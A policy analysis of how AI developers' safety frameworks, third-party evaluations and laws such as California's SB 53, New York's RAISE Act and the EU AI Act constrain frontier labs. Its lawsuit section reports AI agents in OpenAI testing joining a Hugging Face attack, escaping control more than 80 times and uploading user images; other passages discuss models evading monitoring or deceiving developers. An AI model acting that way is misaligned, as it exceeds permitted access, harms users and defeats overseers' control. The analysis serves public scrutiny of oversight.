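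The August wording is the best evidence that Anthropic was not basing its decisions on the threshold. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold. Fifteen months later it thought it might be above a threshold, but told the public that it was below. Anthropic had rewritten its policy in between, and the new version may not require it to respond to uncertainty in the same way. Even so, a company that was basing decisions on the threshold would want its readers to know how close it was.

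The November declaration is harder to interpret because Anthropic gave up so little by making it. The policy did not require the company to stop anything in its situation. Anthropic was also about to tell investors why its business would grow, and a statement that AI is dramatically accelerating its research is good advertising as well as a warning. The training delay it announced three weeks later was apparently not a response to the threshold.

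The best explanation is probably that Anthropic overreached by setting a threshold it could not measure well, though confidence in this is low. Its best tests had saturated, METR had criticized its survey, and the main index could not distinguish 1.5 from 2.8. It is nearly as plausible that Anthropic follows its policy only when that is convenient, because it told the reviewers about its uncertainty first and told the public only when it was preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz had predicted in August that AI companies would adjust or ignore thresholds they crossed without visible harm. Anthropic did not ignore this one, but it had adjusted the definition in both April and July.

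The next risk report, due by about mid-February 2027, should be more informative. Anthropic has now declared the threshold met, so heavy redactions could oblige it to accept an outside review. If the report has redactions on the scale of METR's November assessment and Anthropic decides no review is necessary, that would count against the company.

### How often do companies act on what outsiders find?

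METR's work with Anthropic is one relationship, and an unusually close one. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published in November 2026, looked at how AI companies and policymakers responded to outside evaluations in general. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They found 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports and narrowed them down in two steps:

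1. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the companies' own safety frameworks.
2. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response by the company to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. Policymakers had visibly taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

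The 86 percent of findings with no documented response could include problems that companies fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. Suppose companies fixed 70 percent of the problems but publicly credited the evaluator for only one fix in five. The researchers would then find a documented response to 14 percent of the findings, as they did. They would get the same result if companies fixed only 14 percent and gave credit every time. Readers therefore can't tell from the public record whether the industry is fairly responsible or negligent.

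Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. Their study is therefore better evidence about how open companies are than about whether their commitment to safety is genuine. It still weakens the case of a company that cites its outside evaluations as proof that it takes safety seriously, since an evaluation can't improve a model unless the company acts on it.

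Anthropic's response to METR shows how demanding the definition is. The November 10 declaration came too late for the sample, but it would probably have counted as no response, because it added no safeguard and Anthropic based it on its own expectations rather than on METR's findings. Outsiders can only infer from the dates that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They recommend borrowing formal rules for access, for how companies respond to and fix problems, and for checking that the fixes worked. A company could voluntarily adopt part of this by replying publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing. These replies would also make it much easier to distinguish a company that fixes problems quietly from one that doesn't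 fix them.

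## What does the law require, and who enforces it?

A company that ignores an outside evaluator usually breaks no law. But since January 1, 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer that doesn't follow the safety framework it published under state law. The company writes that framework itself, though, and can keep its stricter promises in a separate document that the law doesn't make binding.

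### How California makes a framework binding

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security for unreleased model weights, and risks from models that the company uses internally. The legislature let companies decide the content, including where to set thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one. A company must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside assessment. Earlier proposals would have required third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe.

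When a company deploys a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card. The company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models. The public can't see these summaries.

Under SB 53, a company can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. This seems to let a company loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and tell the public a few weeks later. The law doesn't make clear which version binds the company in the meantime. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter because it requires the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

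The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Gallagher wrote in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year, which is about $1 million every 26 minutes.

SB 53 can also apply indirectly to a voluntary policy. It bans materially false or misleading statements about a developer's catastrophic risks or how it manages them, and the ban isn't limited to statements about the binding framework. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while ignoring it could therefore break the law.

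A case over a misleading statement would be hard to prove, because SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. In August, for example, Anthropic publicly described how much AI was speeding up its research with more confidence than it held privately. But the public statement matched the company's central estimate, so Anthropic would have a good defense.

### New York and the European Union

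New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which was not yet in force in December 2026. The EU's AI Act already applies to the most capable models. Companies can show they comply with it by signing and following a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | No, it starts on January 1, 2027 | Yes, and the European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
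| What a large developer must publish | Its framework, any changes with reasons, and a report on each new model | Its framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where the public needs them to manage risk |
| Who can see more | The emergency office gets confidential summaries, and the attorney general can subpoena records | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office, which gets fuller documents and can test models |
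| Outside assessment required? | No | No, though the new office can write rules | Generally yes under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, though some summaries give $3 million for repeats | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act would have let the state's attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers will now report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead.

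This could strengthen enforcement because the department already supervises banks and insurers and will be able to write detailed rules for AI developers. Large developers will help pay for the oversight. New York will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, while California normally allows 15 days.

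The EU can impose much larger fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks. A company would not automatically be liable for breaking its own framework, but ignoring it would make it harder to show that the company had met this requirement. The Code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

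European officials may also see more of what a company has promised. OpenAI uses the same public document for California and the EU Code. That document is the company's entire framework in California, but under the EU Code it only summarizes a framework that OpenAI does not publish in full.

### Why companies keep two sets of promises

Anthropic was the first major company to say how it would comply with SB 53. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026.

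Both companies also kept their voluntary policies. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law. Anthropic revised this policy five times in 2026, and its staff might experiment less if every revision created a new legal duty, which is a sensible reason to keep the policy voluntary. But keeping a separate voluntary policy also lets a company choose which of its promises a court can enforce.

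The table compares one commitment from each company.

| Danger | Voluntary policy | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Calls this level Critical, and promises to halt development until OpenAI has specified strong enough safeguards | Calls it Tier 3 in nearly the same words, but ties no particular safeguard or halt to it |
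| Anthropic: a model that could help people make chemical or biological weapons | Promises at least ASL-3 protections | Sets tiers and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards, but makes none of them binding, according to Gallagher |

OpenAI promises in its compliance document not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides what is acceptable. It left out the promise to halt development and the rule on misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex three months earlier. If OpenAI broke either of these omitted commitments now, the attorney general would probably have to argue that it had misled people, rather than that it had broken its framework.

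The compliance documents are weaker in some respects, but they include some risk categories that the companies' voluntary policies don't. Anthropic's covers hacking, which the company removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026. OpenAI's covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a category in its Preparedness Framework.

In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it openly dropped its general promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

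### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI's compliance document sets three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control if it roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by people monitoring its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring can't reliably show whether the model is evading human control. If OpenAI published a model's loss-of-control tier, the public would learn whether the company thought it could still monitor that model effectively.

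In September 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no tiers for any of its major releases since May. According to Forlini, those releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these releases didn't mention the tiers. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but requires them to follow those rules.

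OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the compliance document explained how its practices fit specific regulations. But SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it designated under the law, even if it considers another more important.

OpenAI has a better defense in the wording, which is looser than Forlini's description of it. Forlini describes the company as committed to assigning every new model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. But OpenAI wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set none for manipulation, called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and didn't expressly promise to publish a tier for each model.

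For hacking, OpenAI had published much the same information under another name, because anyone who knew Astra's Critical rating could work out its tier.

The accusation is much stronger for loss of control. In the same document, OpenAI said it currently estimates how likely and how severe this risk is, and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. SB 53 also requires the company to summarize assessments made under the framework. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it owed the public a summary of the result. If it didn't, it probably departed from its framework.

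OpenAI could still argue that other tests in its system cards, such as those for misalignment, amount to a summary. It probably didn't have to publish a tier number, but it may well have been required to give the public a clearer account of loss of control. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

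California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, mainly over the Hugging Face breach. His office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He wants a judge to order the company to change how it operates and to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework.

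The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page. Neither the title page nor the opening summary mentions SB 53 or the missing tiers. SB 53 could still matter, because California's unfair competition law lets the state sue over business practices that break other laws.

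Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments under close monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

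These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the breach.

Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

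The lawsuit could produce better evidence about OpenAI's policies than any review so far, because a court can force a company to hand over emails and approval records. That could take years, though, and the public might never see the records if OpenAI settles.

SB 53 would probably have been a poor basis for suing over the breach itself. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the breach exposed a gap in the law. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

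### Consumer protection, charity and securities law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October, it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners.

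The FTC can act against a company for deceptive or unfair practices without any new AI law. According to Brinsa, a practice is deceptive if the company says or omits something important that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

Either test would be hard to apply to a capability threshold. Few people choose a chatbot because of its developer's biological weapons policy, so a court might not consider a broken threshold important to consumers. A business customer who bought AI agents because the seller said they ran in isolated environments would have a stronger complaint. So would the ChatGPT users whose images leaked. OpenAI said in September that its agents had uploaded 53 user images to outside websites.

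California also has unusual authority over OpenAI because the company began as a charity. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Bonta obtained concessions meant to ensure that the company used its charitable assets properly and put safety first, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The agreement kept the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation in control of the business and required the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources.

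The foundation had a year to appoint another director who did not sit on the company's board. It chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* objects that only two of the foundation's eleven directors are now separate from the company. It also says that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face breach. If it did, we would need to know who took over the team's work before counting the disbanding as evidence that OpenAI neglected its framework.

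One advantage of this agreement over SB 53 is that OpenAI can't rewrite it alone. But it covers who runs the company and how, not what OpenAI must do about a dangerous model, and it doesn't apply to other developers.

Securities law applies to any company that sells shares to the public, and it may have encouraged Anthropic's November declaration about automated AI research. But it protects investors, not the public, so a company could satisfy it by warning investors that it might abandon its safety policy if competitors made the policy too expensive. Ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine OpenAI's planned share sale because of Sam Altman's outside business interests, not safety concerns.

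### Federal proposals and a standards body

Congress could override SB 53, which by its own terms gives way to federal law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or outside verification. If Congress preempted state laws and did nothing else, no American law would specifically require developers to follow their frameworks.

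Anthropic argues that Congress should override state rules on catastrophic risk only if it passes federal rules at least as strict as the strongest in Anthropic's proposal, which covers testing the most capable models and licensing the evaluators. The company would benefit from one set of rules for the whole country, but its condition is a reasonable protection against losing California's SB 53 without a federal replacement.

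Gallagher wants an independent body to write the standards, as already happens in financial auditing, where the nonprofit Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body for AI could define terms that OpenAI left open, such as a "hardened" target. It could also stop a company from replacing a test with an easier version, or at least require the company to report both scores.

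Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Competition could produce better methods, but if developers chose their own regulator they might prefer the most lenient one, so the government would have to be willing to withdraw regulators' licenses.

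### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

Gallagher thinks that Anthropic treated SB 53 as an exercise in minimizing its commitments and that others will follow. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's voluntary policy still includes its promise to halt development, but OpenAI left the promise out of the document that a court can enforce. xAI kept its numerical limit on lying in a December 2025 framework that it said complied with SB 53, then removed the limit six months later.

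But companies have also weakened promises that no law made binding. OpenAI loosened its commitment to outside testing in April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53. Anthropic's promise to pause was still voluntary when the company dropped it, so competition explains that decision better than fear of a fine does.

The fine is probably too small to have much influence. Lawsuits like Bonta's are a bigger threat, because a state can use a broken promise as evidence of deception even if the promise was voluntary. OpenAI has said its Preparedness Framework needs updating. If its lawyers are worried about such lawsuits, the next version will probably be vaguer about when development must stop. If that version keeps a clear duty to halt, that would count against the theory that the risk of lawsuits makes policies vaguer.

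Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser, sees an advantage in SB 53's lack of detailed rules. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Anthropic's experience supports him, since the company had to clarify its threshold for automated AI research twice within five months of introducing it, which a legislature would have found much harder.

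SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident also seems to support Ball, because it was one of the more specific parts of the law and it did not cover the first major incident. But lawmakers had narrowed parts of the definition in late amendments, so the gap may be due to political bargaining rather than the difficulty of predicting what AI will do.

OpenAI's compliance document is a better test because it is meant to comply with both California's loose rules and the EU's more detailed ones. The EU Code requires companies to address harmful manipulation, so OpenAI included it, even though it had dropped political persuasion from its voluntary policy the year before. But OpenAI set no tiers for manipulation, offered no good way to measure it, and said its approach was still at an early stage.

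The EU did better on procedure. For models covered by European law, OpenAI promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to write a plan to fix any failure to follow the Code. It makes neither promise for California. Ball is probably right that legislators shouldn't set capability thresholds, but they can require regular reviews, outside checks and advance notice of changes without predicting how AI will develop.

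OpenAI now supports some requirements of this kind. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company originally opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. Its requests included independent audits and controls for shutting models down. Even without a new law, SB 53 would make both binding on OpenAI as soon as the company wrote them into its own compliance document.
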